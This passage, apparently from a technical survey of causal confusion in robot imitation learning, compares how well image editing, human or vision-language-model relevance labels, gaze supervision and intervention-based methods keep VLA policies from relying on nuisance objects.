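The procedure was essential. When Pangaonkar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same kind of records and simply asked it to remove as few distractors as possible, its choices were inconsistent. Of the 25 episodes they examined, it removed every distractor in four and removed a cup that the task required in twelve. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the full procedure correctly 95% of the time on the physical robot. They did not repeat the open-ended test with this model, so it may do better on that test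 than the older one.

Even with the procedure, the model infers relevance partly from which objects usually appear together. The bin for discarded objects was in the workspace in all ten recorded episodes, and the model consistently classified it as relevant to the task. This did no harm because the policy had succeeded with the bin present. StageCraft learns which scenes suit the policy, which is more useful here than identifying which objects the task requires.

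### An erased object is still on the table

Inpainting the kettle does not stop the robot's arm from hitting it. Hancock et al. avoided this problem by choosing distractors that did not affect the robot's required path. Song et al. and Liao et al. measured whether the VLA completed its task, which a robot can do even if it knocks something over.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) measures how often that happens without any editing. The team placed obstacles in the space the arm sweeps through during a normal demonstration, and counted a collision with an object when the robot shifted it by more than 1 cm or turned it by more than about 6 degrees. For three VLAs, the share of episodes with such collisions rose from 3% in clear scenes to 27–37% in cluttered ones. The best of them, π0.5, completed 61% of cluttered tasks, but only 48% without any collision, including hard contact with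 furniture. *Distracted Robot* counts any touch as a collision, and on that stricter measure π0's success rate falls from 47% to 9%.

Policies can learn to avoid obstacles, and editing does more harm to those that have than to those that hardly avoid them. Li and colleagues trained one version of π0.5 on clear scenes and another on the same number of demonstrations in which a motion planner steered around clutter, then tested both on 12 tasks. The collision-free success rate in cluttered scenes was 16% for the first version and 38% for the second. A policy needs an obstacle to appear in its input to avoid it, so erasing the obstacle would probably bring back the collisions.

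Liao and colleagues handle the collision problem when they simplify a scene for a conventional motion planner, which doesn't plan to move irrelevant objects but still checks for collisions with them. A VLA has no separate collision check, so for π0.5 the same objects disappear entirely. Adding a check outside the policy seems feasible, but it would need the three-dimensional position of every erased object. StageCraft avoids the problem for objects that the robot can pick up and put elsewhere.

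### Artefacts and cues that nobody would list

Every edit also replaces an unfamiliar object with pixels that are themselves unfamiliar to the policy. In the spoon task, filling the clutter with a flat colour instead of inpainting it lost 21 of the 34.5 points that inpainting had gained. Editing errors near the gripper are especially risky. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) hid different parts of the image from six policies, and hiding the gripper did the most damage, far more than hiding the target. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) avoids artefacts by giving the visual encoder masks that mark the important objects, without removing any pixels. The policy then has to work with that encoder's features, so the method can't simply be added to a VLA that is already trained.

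Some disturbances have no outline, so they are hard to erase from an image. Wu and colleagues moved a patch of light in an otherwise unchanged scene, and OpenVLA's action predictions became 36% worse. Moving a drawer handle made them 32% worse. A person, GPT-4o or a prepared clutter list would be unlikely to include the light among the distractors. BYOVLA's perturbation test could detect such a cue in principle, but it only examines regions that GPT-4o has already named. StageCraft works only with separate objects that the robot can move.

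### Erasing a bowl that the policy relies on

Run-time editing suits new distractors, because removing the kettle brings the image closer to the demonstrations. Removing a nuisance object that was present in the demonstrations has the opposite effect. If a policy has learned to find the cup by moving to the right of the bowl, erasing the bowl removes the only cue it uses. Dai and colleagues' robot could not make coffee without the bowl, and inpainting over the bowl removes it from the policy's input just as physically taking it away does.

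BYOVLA would make this mistake. GPT-4o would probably label the bowl irrelevant, and the perturbation test would show that the policy reacts strongly to it, so both conditions for erasing it would hold. BYOVLA would also erase the six cubes in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Most transfers failed when those cubes were removed from the table, and erasing them from the image could well have the same effect.

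Failures of the contrastive methods are harder to notice. If the policy ignores the cup, erasing the cup does not change its prediction, so there is no difference to amplify. TAG's training may even strengthen the policy's reliance on the bowl, because some training images hide the cup but leave the bowl visible, while the target action stays the same. OREO is better in this respect because it hides the bowl as often as the cup.

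StageCraft would leave the bowl in place if the bowl had been in every successful episode. The robot would then keep making coffee as long as nobody moved the bowl. Apart from TAG, which retrains the policy, these methods don't change what the policy has learned. None of the experiments included a known nuisance object in the training data.

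## Relevance supplied during training by people or by vision-language models

Erasing the bowl at run time removes the cue that a confused policy relies on. If a person or a vision-language model indicates what is relevant during training, the policy may never learn to rely on the bowl, and the camera images can stay unedited at run time. In CIVIL, the teacher marks and names the relevant objects. GABRIL uses recordings of the teacher's gaze, and AutoFocus-IL uses a vision-language model to pick out the objects.

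### Why demonstrations alone leave the answer open

Dai and colleagues justify CIVIL with an argument about linear policies. Stack the robot's states and observations into a matrix $[X\,Y]$ with one row per recorded moment, and the expert's actions into a matrix $U$. Suppose the expert follows true weights $W^*$ without noise, so that $U = [X\,Y]\,W^*$. If no column of $[X\,Y]$ is a combination of the others, least squares recovers $W^*$ exactly. Otherwise there are non-zero matrices $V$ that satisfy

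$$[X\,Y]\,V = 0, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \hat{W} = W^* + V$$

fits the demonstrations just as well as $W^*$ does. Held-out demonstrations from the same kitchen also give zero when multiplied by $V$, so they reveal no error. If the bowl and the cup move independently at test time, $[X\,Y]_{\text{test}}\,V \neq 0$ and the robot's actions are wrong.

In the coffee task, let $c$ and $b$ be the positions of the cup and the bowl, each measured in centimetres from its own average. In every demonstration $b = c$. The expert's rule is to move to $c$, but for any number $v$, the rule

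$$(1 - v)\,c + v\,b$$

gives the same movements. If someone then moves the bowl by 20 cm, the hand misses the cup by $20v$ cm. The standard least-squares solution takes the smallest weights that fit, which gives $v = 0.5$ and a miss of 10 cm.

This effect requires an exact linear dependence between inputs, so Dai and colleagues overstate it when they write that any non-zero correlation is enough. If the bowl's position varied even slightly relative to the cup's, noise-free data would allow only the correct solution. Real demonstrations are noisy, however, so a strong but imperfect correlation would still leave the weights poorly determined.

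### CIVIL: markers and spoken descriptions

In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects before demonstrating a task, and a camera reads the markers' positions and orientations. During the demonstration, the teacher also mentions what matters, such as the cup or the light on the coffee machine. A video segmentation model uses these words to draw boxes around objects, and more boxes come from the markers. CIVIL then blacks out everything outside the boxes and paints over the markers.

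Training has two phases. In the first, an encoder $f$ turns the masked image $y'$ and the robot's joint state $x$ into a short list of features. Some of these have to reproduce the marker readings, and the rest can hold anything that helps predict the expert's action $u$. Writing $\pi$ for the policy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIVIL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(u \mid x, f(x, y'))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log h(b \mid f(x, y')_{\text{explicit}})\right]$$

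where $h$ predicts the marker readings from their share of the features. In the second phase, a new encoder $c_\lambda$ learns to extract the same features from the full image $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} = \sum \left\lVert f(x, y') - c_\lambda(x, y) \right\rVert^2$$

The robot then uses $c_\lambda$ and needs no markers, spoken words or segmentation model.

The second phase can bring back the original problem. The full image shows the bowl again, and in the demonstrations the bowl predicts the cup's features as well as the cup does. The new encoder could therefore learn to predict the cup's features from the bowl.

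CIVIL protects against causal confusion with play data, which are extra scenes with markers and descriptions but no demonstrated actions. If the teacher moves the bowl and the cup separately in these scenes, the encoder has to attend to the cup. Dai and colleagues call play data optional, and their experiments do not separate its effect from that of the masks and markers, but it looks essential when a nuisance object never varies in the demonstrations.

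CIVIL's simulated tasks placed irrelevant objects at random, so they contained no nuisance objects. In one task, the robot learned from 120 demonstrations to pick up a block from the left or right side of a table. At test time CIVIL almost always picked it up from the centre too, while five baselines succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL's training data also included randomly arranged play scenes labelled with the block's position, and those positions probably included the centre.

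The tests on a physical Franka arm did put nuisance objects in the training data:

| Task | What held in every demonstration | Demonstrations | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stir vegetables or scoop meat | A tomato can accompanied the vegetables, a sauce bottle the meat | 20 | 40 |
| Press a red button | A yellow cup stood behind the button | 10 | 9 |
| Pick up a cup | A bowl stood in front of the cup | 20 | 16 |
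| Pull a bowl to the centre | The bowl held a toy aubergine and stood behind a toy carrot | 20 | 24 |

At test time, Dai and colleagues randomised the positions of the irrelevant objects and moved every target except the pan to a new place. They averaged the results over three training runs. CIVIL did significantly better on all four tasks than FiLM, a policy that adjusts its visual features to the instruction, and Task-VIOLA, a version of VIOLA that receives outlines of the relevant objects.

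Task-VIOLA succeeded in less than 15% of trials on every task, although a person had specified the relevant objects. Dai and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it also received features of the whole image, including nuisance objects, and because its segmenter often lost objects that the gripper was touching.

Few other manipulation experiments break a link between an object and the expert's actions so deliberately. But no policy in this comparison trained on demonstrations without the link, so it is unclear how many of the baselines' failures came from the nuisance objects and how many from having only 10 or 20 demonstrations. CIVIL also learned from the markers exactly where the targets were, which would help in any scene. Dai and colleagues did not test OREO.

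### Is the extra teaching worth the time?

In a user study, ten people taught the robot to place a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach with markers and descriptions and five minutes to teach by demonstration alone. They gave about nine demonstrations with the markers and descriptions and eleven without. Attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds.

Dai and colleagues then trained each method on seven minutes of pooled data, which came to 13 demonstrations for CIVIL and 15 for behavioural cloning. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of trials and cloning in about 40%. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, so beginners might find the markers harder to use.

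The other objects on the table were placed randomly, so this experiment did not test causal confusion. The cup always started in the same position, yet the cloned policy failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for CIVIL. The time spent on markers was evidently worthwhile, but much of the benefit may have come from more precise grasping.

### GABRIL: where the demonstrator looked

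A teacher who uses CIVIL has to decide what to mark. Banayeeanzade and colleagues instead take the information from the demonstrator's eyes. In GABRIL, an eye tracker under the monitor records the point $(x_i, y_i)$ at which the person looks during frame $i$. GABRIL turns the points from neighbouring frames into a map of blurred spots:

$$\bar{g}_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\, \mathcal{N}\left([x_{i+j}, y_{i+j}],\ \gamma^2 \beta^{-2|j|} I\right)$$

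Each spot is a Gaussian $\mathcal{N}$ with width $\gamma$ in the current frame. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1, spots from more distant frames are weaker and wider. The map includes future frames because people often look at an object shortly before it matters. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it becomes the target $g_i$ in the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \frac{\lambda}{NM} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \right\rVert_F^2$$

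The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. In the second, $\psi(o_i)$ is the encoder's last feature map for image $o_i$, $\phi$ turns it into a map of how active each location is, $N$ is the number of images and $M$ the number of pixels. The policy therefore learns strong features where the person looked and weak ones elsewhere, and it needs no gaze data at test time.

The Atari tests covered 15 games, with and without the previous action printed on the screen. They are the only tests of these three methods that include OREO, which drops image codes at random. The table gives the average improvement over cloning. GMD is an older method that uses gaze to decide which features to drop.

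| Method | Unaltered games | Previous action printed |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GABRIL with GMD | 22.7% | 32.7% |

OREO and GABRIL did equally well on the unaltered games. With the misleading number on the screen, GABRIL's advantage over cloning doubled while OREO's shrank slightly, as one would expect if gaze supplies information that random dropping lacks. OREO still scored higher than GABRIL on six of the 15 games. Gaze also did not remove the number's influence, since GABRIL's scores fell on 14 games when the number appeared. In Q*bert, for example, its score fell from 9,306 to 5,840.

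The test also favoured gaze. The number appears to have been added to the images after they were recorded, in which case the players could not have seen it. A bowl beside a cup, by contrast, is in plain view throughout a demonstration and could draw the demonstrator's gaze. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also told participants to look only at the screen, and discarded episodes in which they were distracted or played poorly.

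GABRIL's formal justification assumes that changing a nuisance never changes where the expert looks. Under that assumption, a policy ignores nuisances if its features contain only information from the gaze map. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts do get distracted and that a useful policy needs more than the gaze map. The guarantee therefore does not cover the policies they trained.

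They also tested GABRIL on driving in CARLA, where it raised the driving score by 8.2 points on familiar routes and 8.5 on new ones. This score combines route completion with safety. They left OREO out of that comparison because it trained too slowly.

The two data sets took 1,160 minutes of play and 71 minutes of driving. In the two games where the amount of gaze data was varied, GABRIL still performed reasonably well with gaze for only 20% of the data.

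### Gaze on a physical robot

Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not test manipulation, and they expect gaze to be noisier when the demonstrator works in an open room. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by having operators control a two-armed robot while watching its camera images on an eye-tracking screen. Twenty people recorded 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, which took about 100 hours in total.

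An operator sees one camera view at a time but the policy uses several, so the system calculates where each gaze point would fall in the other views. This worked for 71% of the targets on the right wrist camera and 79% on the left. For the rest, the system used the centre of the image as the gaze point.

During training, a penalty pulls the policy's attention $S$ over image patches towards the gaze distribution $G$:

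$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, S)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first. Across 18 physical tasks with 100 trials each, using gaze raised π0.5's success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%. The rate rose from 55.8% to 66.8% in familiar scenes and from 40.3% to 50.3% in altered ones, some of which had new distractors. Gaze made the policy better at the tasks but not specifically more robust, since success dropped about as much from familiar to altered scenes with gaze as without it. None of the tests included a deliberate nuisance object.

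On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also varied the penalty and its target:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 59.5% |
| Real gaze, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 73.5% |
| Real gaze, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 58.0% |
| Real gaze, $\lambda = 10$ | 38.0% |
| Gaze predicted by a model | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Whole image equally | 49.5% |

The last two rows rule out the explanation that any pressure on attention helps. The range of useful penalties is narrow, since a penalty ten times the best one eliminated the gain. Predicted gaze, which needs no eye tracker, gave about half the benefit of real gaze. However, *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which also uses model-generated gaze, reports one task on which the baseline did better, so predicted gaze does not reliably help.

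### Does gaze mark causes or only interest?

People mostly look at what they are about to touch, so in the coffee task the expert would usually look at the cup. But people also take account of objects they don't look at directly. An expert who steers around the red kettle may see it only in peripheral vision, and training with the gaze map would then discourage the policy from representing an obstacle it needs to avoid.

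The opposite error could also occur. A teacher may glance at the bowl to check that the gripper will clear it, or just because it is shiny, and the eye tracker records both glances in the same way. Averaging over many frames and people removes stray glances, but not a habit that most teachers share. The results with real gaze show that gaze is informative on average, which is a weaker claim than the assumption behind GABRIL. Testing that assumption would require recording gaze with the bowl in view, moving the bowl, and checking whether the gaze pattern changes.

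### AutoFocus-IL: a model in place of the eye tracker

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to select the objects that matter. Given 25 frames from a demonstration, the model first describes the task and lists objects that might appear. A detector finds these objects in every frame and tracks them. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the model receives the current image, the expert's action and the list of objects, and picks those that matter for that action.

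AutoFocus-IL then draws a blurred spot at the centre of each chosen object, as GABRIL does for gaze, using the current frame and the four before it. With the resulting map $g_t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \lambda \left\lVert (1 - g_t) \odot \psi^2(o_t) \right\rVert_2$$

GABRIL asks for strong features at the marked places, whereas this penalty only discourages features elsewhere.

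The blur limits how well the penalty can separate neighbouring objects. With the settings used in the robot tests, a spot centred on a stationary cup still has 73% of its full strength 30 pixels away, assuming the map is 256 pixels wide like the policy's images. A bowl at that distance would therefore get only about a quarter of the full penalty.

Gong and colleagues reused the CARLA recordings made for GABRIL and created a second version with icons on each frame showing the previous steering, throttle and braking. The table gives driving scores, and the gaze column gives the best score among six gaze-based methods for each row.

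| Routes | Cloning | GABRIL | Best with gaze | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 47.8 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 62.4 |
| New | 12.2 | 19.9 | 28.7 | 30.2 |
| Familiar, with icons | 32.8 | 40.7 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| New, with icons | 8.8 | 19.7 | 21.9 | 26.8 |

AutoFocus-IL had the highest score in every row, but each figure comes from only 20 drives, and its standard errors are about 3 to 4 points. The vision-language model's choices were at least about as useful as recorded gaze. As with OREO in the Atari games, the nuisance still lowered scores. On familiar routes, scores fell by 15.1 points for cloning and 17.6 for AutoFocus-IL when the icons were present. On new routes, both fell by about 3.4 points.

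### Lifting a carrot and pulling a pot

The robot tests used a WidowX arm with a single camera and two tasks, Lift Carrot and Pull Pot. Gong and colleagues also created a confounded version of each task by placing irrelevant objects in the background. They treated the four set-ups as separate tasks and trained on 100 demonstrations of each, so the training data for the confounded versions included the irrelevant objects. They then tested each policy in ten trials.

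| Task | Cloning | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift Carrot | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Lift Carrot, confounded | 1/10 | 7/10 |
| Pull Pot | 2/10 | 8/10 |
| Pull Pot, confounded | 0/10 | 6/10 |

With background objects, AutoFocus-IL succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and cloning in one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The cause is less clear, because Gong and colleagues do not report whether the objects' positions were linked to the expert's actions or whether anyone moved the objects before the trials. A policy that relied on the background would have kept working if everything had stayed in place. Cloning could have failed because the objects moved, which would fit causal confusion, or because clutter made the task harder to learn from 100 demonstrations.

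AutoFocus-IL's lead over behaviour cloning grew from eight successes out of 20 without the background objects to twelve with them. Even this increase is hard to interpret, because cloning succeeded so rarely at pulling the pot that its score could not fall much further. Dai and colleagues' tests are clearer because they specify which object accompanied which action and randomise the objects' positions afterwards.

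Behavior cloning was also the only baseline. Gong and colleagues point out that GABRIL needs gaze data, which they did not have for the robot. OREO needs neither gaze data nor labels, but they did not test it in CARLA or on the arm.

### When the label is wrong

Every value of $v$ in the rule $(1 - v)\,c + v\,b$ fits the demonstrations, so the label can determine which object the policy follows. If the label correctly names the cup, a penalty $\lambda v^2$ on the bowl's weight makes $v = 0$ the best choice, however small $\lambda$ is. If the label names the bowl instead, the penalty becomes $\lambda (1 - v)^2$ and the best choice is $v = 1$. The hand then misses the cup by the full 20 cm, twice as far as with the standard least-squares solution. If the label names both objects, neither weight is penalized, so the penalty does not determine $v$.

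A light penalty is enough only if the cup predicts the action as precisely as the bowl does. In the earlier dropout example, the camera's view of the cup was noisy and cloning put all its weight on the bowl. Adding a penalty $\lambda w_b^2$ to cloning's squared error there gives

$$w_b = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + \lambda}$$

so $\lambda = 0.2$ halves the bowl's weight, but cutting it to a tenth takes $\lambda = 1.8$. Pani and colleagues' results suggest that real policies may not tolerate a strong penalty. A correct label can therefore fail when the nuisance is much easier to see than the cause. It can also fail because the features at the cup's location already contain information about its surroundings, which none of these penalties removes.

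If the teacher forgets an object in CIVIL, the mask hides it completely during training, so the policy cannot learn to use it. AutoFocus-IL only discourages the policy from using an omitted object, and the cloning loss can counteract this. Dai and colleagues expect teachers to forget or misname objects in tasks with many relevant parts, and suggest that the robot prompt them during the demonstration.

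A vision-language model contains information that the coffee demonstrations lack, namely that making coffee takes a cup. It can still misjudge which objects are relevant. The model in StageCraft classified a bin as relevant partly because the bin was in every recorded scene, and a model could make the same mistake with a bowl that accompanies every cup.

Gong and colleagues neither measured how often their model chose the wrong objects nor trained policies on deliberately wrong maps. The closest evidence is a test in which the maps used only the current frame, so that a missed detection left a gap. The average driving score fell from 41.0 to 28.3, not far above cloning's 25.4. The detector also missed the robot's gripper, so Gong and colleagues had to fine-tune a second detector to find it, which presumably required some labelled images.

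Timing can also cause errors, because AutoFocus-IL queries the model again only when an object appears or disappears. If the coffee capsule is in view from the start, the model may reasonably leave it out of the relevant objects while the robot reaches for the cup. If no object then enters or leaves the view, the capsule is still left out when the robot turns to it, and the penalty applies to the object the robot has to pick up.

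## Finding out which features matter by intervening

Objects chosen using markers, gaze or vision-language models may not be the ones that matter, but an experiment can test the choice. If someone moves the bowl but not the cup, the expert still reaches for the cup, while a robot that relies on the bowl misses it.

### Why more of the same demonstrations do not help

Dai and colleagues' argument that the demonstrations cannot show which object matters was about linear policies, but it holds for any network. Suppose the bowl's position $b$ is always some fixed function $h(c)$ of the cup's position $c$. For any policy $\pi(c, b)$ that uses both positions, there is a second policy that ignores the bowl:

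$$\pi'(c, b) = \pi(c, h(c))$$

The two differ only where $b \neq h(c)$, and the demonstrations contain no such frame.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about two-armed robots in *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule*. If the left arm always finishes before the right arm starts, the task may require that order, or it may just be the demonstrator's habit. In four public datasets, they found 266 tasks that allowed more than one schedule, but only 3.4% of these showed more than one. Demonstrations that can distinguish a requirement from a habit are evidently rare unless someone plans to collect them.

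Statistical tests for causes do not solve the problem. De Haan and colleagues tried one on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The learner received two true causes of the expert's action and one nuisance variable, the previous action. Taken alone, the causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance shared 0.65. A standard test measures how much of this information remains once the previous state and action are known. The results were 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so the test would reject all three as causes. It fails because the previous state and action determine the car's current state, which therefore adds almost no information.

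### CCIL: one policy for every mask

De Haan and colleagues' remedy, often called CCIL after the title of their paper, starts from an observation $x$ that consists of $n$ separate features. A mask $G$ has a 1 for each feature that the policy may use and a 0 for each feature that it may not. Thirty features allow over a billion masks, too many to train a policy for each. CCIL therefore trains one network $f_\phi$ that works with any mask:

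$$\pi_G(x) = f_\phi([x \odot G,\ G]), \qquad \min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_G\left[\ell\left(f_\phi([x \odot G,\ G]),\ a\right)\right]$$

Training draws a new random mask each time and compares the network's prediction with the expert's action $a$. The network also receives the mask, so it can learn a different rule for each set of visible features.

This stage uses only the demonstrations, so a mask that keeps the bowl can look as good as one that keeps the cup. The second stage compares masks by running the policy:

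1. Draw a mask with probability proportional to $e^{\langle w, G \rangle}$, where $w$ holds one weight per feature and starts at zero.
2. Run $\pi_G$ for one episode and record the total reward.
3. Fit $w$ to all the masks and rewards so far by linear regression, then repeat.

Finally, CCIL keeps the features with positive weights. Because the fit is linear, it estimates only $n$ weights instead of a score for every mask.

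Suppose someone moved the bowl before the trials. The policy succeeds 90% of the time with only the cup visible, 50% with both objects visible, and 10% with only the bowl visible or with neither visible. If each mask gets the same number of trials, a feature's weight is the average success rate with it visible minus the average with it hidden. The cup's weight is $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$ and the bowl's is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, so the final mask hides the bowl.

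A second version needs no reward. It runs the policies, finds the states where the actions differ most between masks, and has the expert choose an action in each. It then selects the mask whose policy agrees most with the expert's choices.

Both versions found the true causes on MountainCar and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Running the policy took tens of episodes and led to better final rewards. On Hopper, GAIL, which learns by trial and error to behave like the demonstrator, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. DAgger, in which an expert labels the states the robot visits, needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards.

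To measure what the search adds, one baseline used the same network, trained with the same random masks, but ran it with every feature visible, which amounts to ordinary dropout. This helped on both tasks but did significantly worse than CCIL. On three Atari games, it helped in only one, while CCIL improved all three. Hiding features at random, as OREO also does, is therefore less effective than finding out which ones to hide.

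### Why CCIL struggled on images

To extract separate features from Atari game images, de Haan and colleagues trained a β-VAE, an autoencoder with an extra penalty that encourages each number in its compressed version of the image to describe one independent aspect of the scene. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

In Pong and UpNDown, the search raised the policy's score to that of a policy trained without the misleading number on the screen. But that comparison policy also used compressed images, which had already lowered its score. Asking the expert did not work at all on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

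They also tested mixed features by rotating the MountainCar input so that each number combined position, velocity and the previous action. The final reward fell from −137 to −145 when the search used policy runs and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries. In a kitchen scene, a single number might describe both the cup and the bowl, and then no mask could remove one without the other. Slots would separate them better, but the cup can be assigned to a different slot in each image, so a fixed mask over slots would not work.

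CCIL depends on its trials as well as its features. Without the trials, it did no better than plain cloning in Park and colleagues' Atari tests. The trials must also separate the cause from the nuisance. In Pong they do this automatically, because the number on the screen shows the policy's own last move and a policy that copies it soon goes wrong. But the robot's movements do not rearrange the bowl. In the usual kitchen, the policy would succeed 90% of the time with the cup, the bowl or both visible, so CCIL would give both features a weight of 0.4 and keep the bowl.

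### Initial state interventions: changing where the expert starts

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires only that whoever records the demonstrations can choose the starting state, for example by placing the objects at random. The method uses no rewards and no extra questions to the expert.

The method then tests each feature $O^o$ of the first frame. It keeps the feature if some variable $S^s$ of the true starting state, such as an object's position, is statistically dependent on both the feature and one of the expert's first $H$ actions:

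$$S_1^s \not\perp O_1^o \quad \text{and} \quad S_1^s \not\perp A_{t}^a \quad \text{for some } s,\ a \text{ and } t \leq H$$

The method masks a feature if it finds no dependence. To measure dependence, it takes one pair of values from each demonstration and computes Hoeffding's D, which is positive when two quantities are related in any way, not just linearly. BYOVLA also intervenes and measures the response, but it tests the policy rather than the expert.

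The method uses the first frame because the same earlier events affect everything in later frames. Once a car is moving, for example, a brake light and a pedestrian are both correlated with braking. In the first frame, the only possible common cause is whatever determined the starting state, and random placement removes its influence.

Pfrommer and colleagues assume that cause and effect work the same way at every time step, that the expert responds only to features that reflect the true state, and that it does so within $H$ steps. They also assume, as a technical condition, that the probabilities vary smoothly.

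Under these assumptions, the paper proves that the method almost surely never masks a feature that influences the expert, provided that the starting states cover every possibility and the number of demonstrations grows without limit. The method may still keep a nuisance feature, but this is safer than masking a necessary one, because a policy with an extra feature may still work, while one with the cup masked will not.

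Both conditions are hard to meet in practice. With few demonstrations, a weak but real influence can fall below the test's threshold. Covering every starting state would require starting some demonstrations with the cup already in the gripper. Otherwise, the expert's first actions might never depend on the coffee capsule, and the method would mask it.

Both experiments used simple simulations. In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, a coloured square in the corner showed the previous force on the cart. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, the position of a red dot showed the previous two torques. No action precedes the first frame, so the square and the dot were random in that frame, which let the test single them out.

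With 1,000 expert runs for CartPole and 2,000 for Reacher, the masked policy did much better than plain cloning on both tasks. On CartPole, it did nearly as well as a policy trained with the square covered by hand. On Reacher, a gap remained, which Pfrommer and colleagues attribute to their β-VAE separating the features imperfectly.

If someone placed the bowl and the cup independently before each demonstration, the method would also mask the bowl. The mask would hardly be necessary in that case, because the bowl, unlike the coloured square, does not start to change with the expert's actions after the first frame.

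### How many demonstrations have to separate the cup from the bowl?

The linear example used for dropout gives an idea. The policy's view of the cup is slightly noisy, and in the original demonstrations the bowl predicts the action perfectly. Now suppose that in a share $q$ of the demonstrations someone puts the bowl in a random place. With $r = 1 - q$, cloning chooses the weights

$$w_c = \frac{1 - r^2}{1.25 - r^2}, \qquad w_b = \frac{0.25\,r}{1.25 - r^2}$$

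The table gives the expected error when the bowl is later in a random place, and when someone removes the bowl, which makes its input zero.

| Share of demonstrations changed | Bowl moved | Bowl absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

In this example, dropout had an error of 0.72, and a policy that saw only the cup had an error of 0.20. Moving the bowl in one out of ten demonstrations therefore helps more than dropout, and moving it in half of them is almost as good as a perfect mask. If the view of the cup were noiseless, moving the bowl in any nonzero share of the demonstrations would be enough.

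Removing the bowl helps less, because scenes without it are always consistent with the rule "follow the bowl when it is there". A neural network could also learn this rule under OREO.

If only a few demonstrations separate the two objects, a developer can also remove misleading demonstrations, as *CUPID* did with half of those for book pulling.

### Varying the scene while recording

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on a physical robot in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They fine-tuned π0 on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position, target object and instruction. When they gave the policy one set's instruction from the other set's camera position, it often carried out the task demonstrated from that position. It succeeded in only 20% of these trials.

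Adding demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both camera positions, then raised success to 75%, and the policy stopped choosing its task by camera position. The new data never showed either original object from the other camera position, so developers may not have to separate every pair of features that occur together. However, this result may not apply to misleading features other than viewpoint, and some of the improvement may have come from having more training data.

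Xing and colleagues explain the result with a measure of how strongly a relevant factor $u$ and an irrelevant factor $v$ go together:

$$\bar{I}(u, v) = \frac{2\,I(u, v)}{H(u) + H(v)}$$

Here $I$ is the information that the factors share and $H$ is the variety of each, both in bits. The measure is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sets with no values in common, the measure equals $4/(C + 4)$, where $C$ is the total variety within the sets. With one object position and one viewpoint per set, $C = 0$ and the measure is 1. With two of each, $C = 4$ and the measure is 0.5. More variety within each set weakens the link between the factors, but removing it completely requires overlap between the sets.

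More varied training data can even do harm. In simulation, when Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. Likewise, recording the coffee task with ten different bowls would not help if every bowl stood just to the left of the cup.

Rearranging objects by hand takes time, so *WorldAug* (Kabir, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a second robot to add and move irrelevant objects between episodes. The first robot repeats a pick-and-place task that a person has demonstrated once for each target. Eight such demonstrations produced 480 more. Training π0.5 on the new dataset instead of 16 manual demonstrations raised its success rate from 4% to 67% with 11 distractors on the table, and from 8% to 96% with the target in varied positions and no distractors. The new dataset was about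 30 times larger, so variety alone does not explain the gain. The first robot also plans its motion around a target that a person has selected, so a nearby bowl affects its actions only as an obstacle.

*Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) had a second person move the target or its container, or change the instruction, while the operator was working. A policy trained on a fifth of this data averaged 65% success, against 24% for one trained on a full conventional dataset. The conventional demonstrations kept the target near the centre of the table, and the policy trained on them failed completely when the target was elsewhere. The result therefore mainly shows the value of varied target positions. Moving the cup during the reach would also make its position vary independently of the bowl's, as long as the second person left the bowl alone.

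### Editing the recordings afterwards

Developers who cannot make new recordings can edit the images they already have. Xing and colleagues swapped the target objects between their two sets of recordings. On a physical robot, this reduced reliance on the misleading cue from 0.8 to 0.25, as scored by a person on a scale from 0 to 1.

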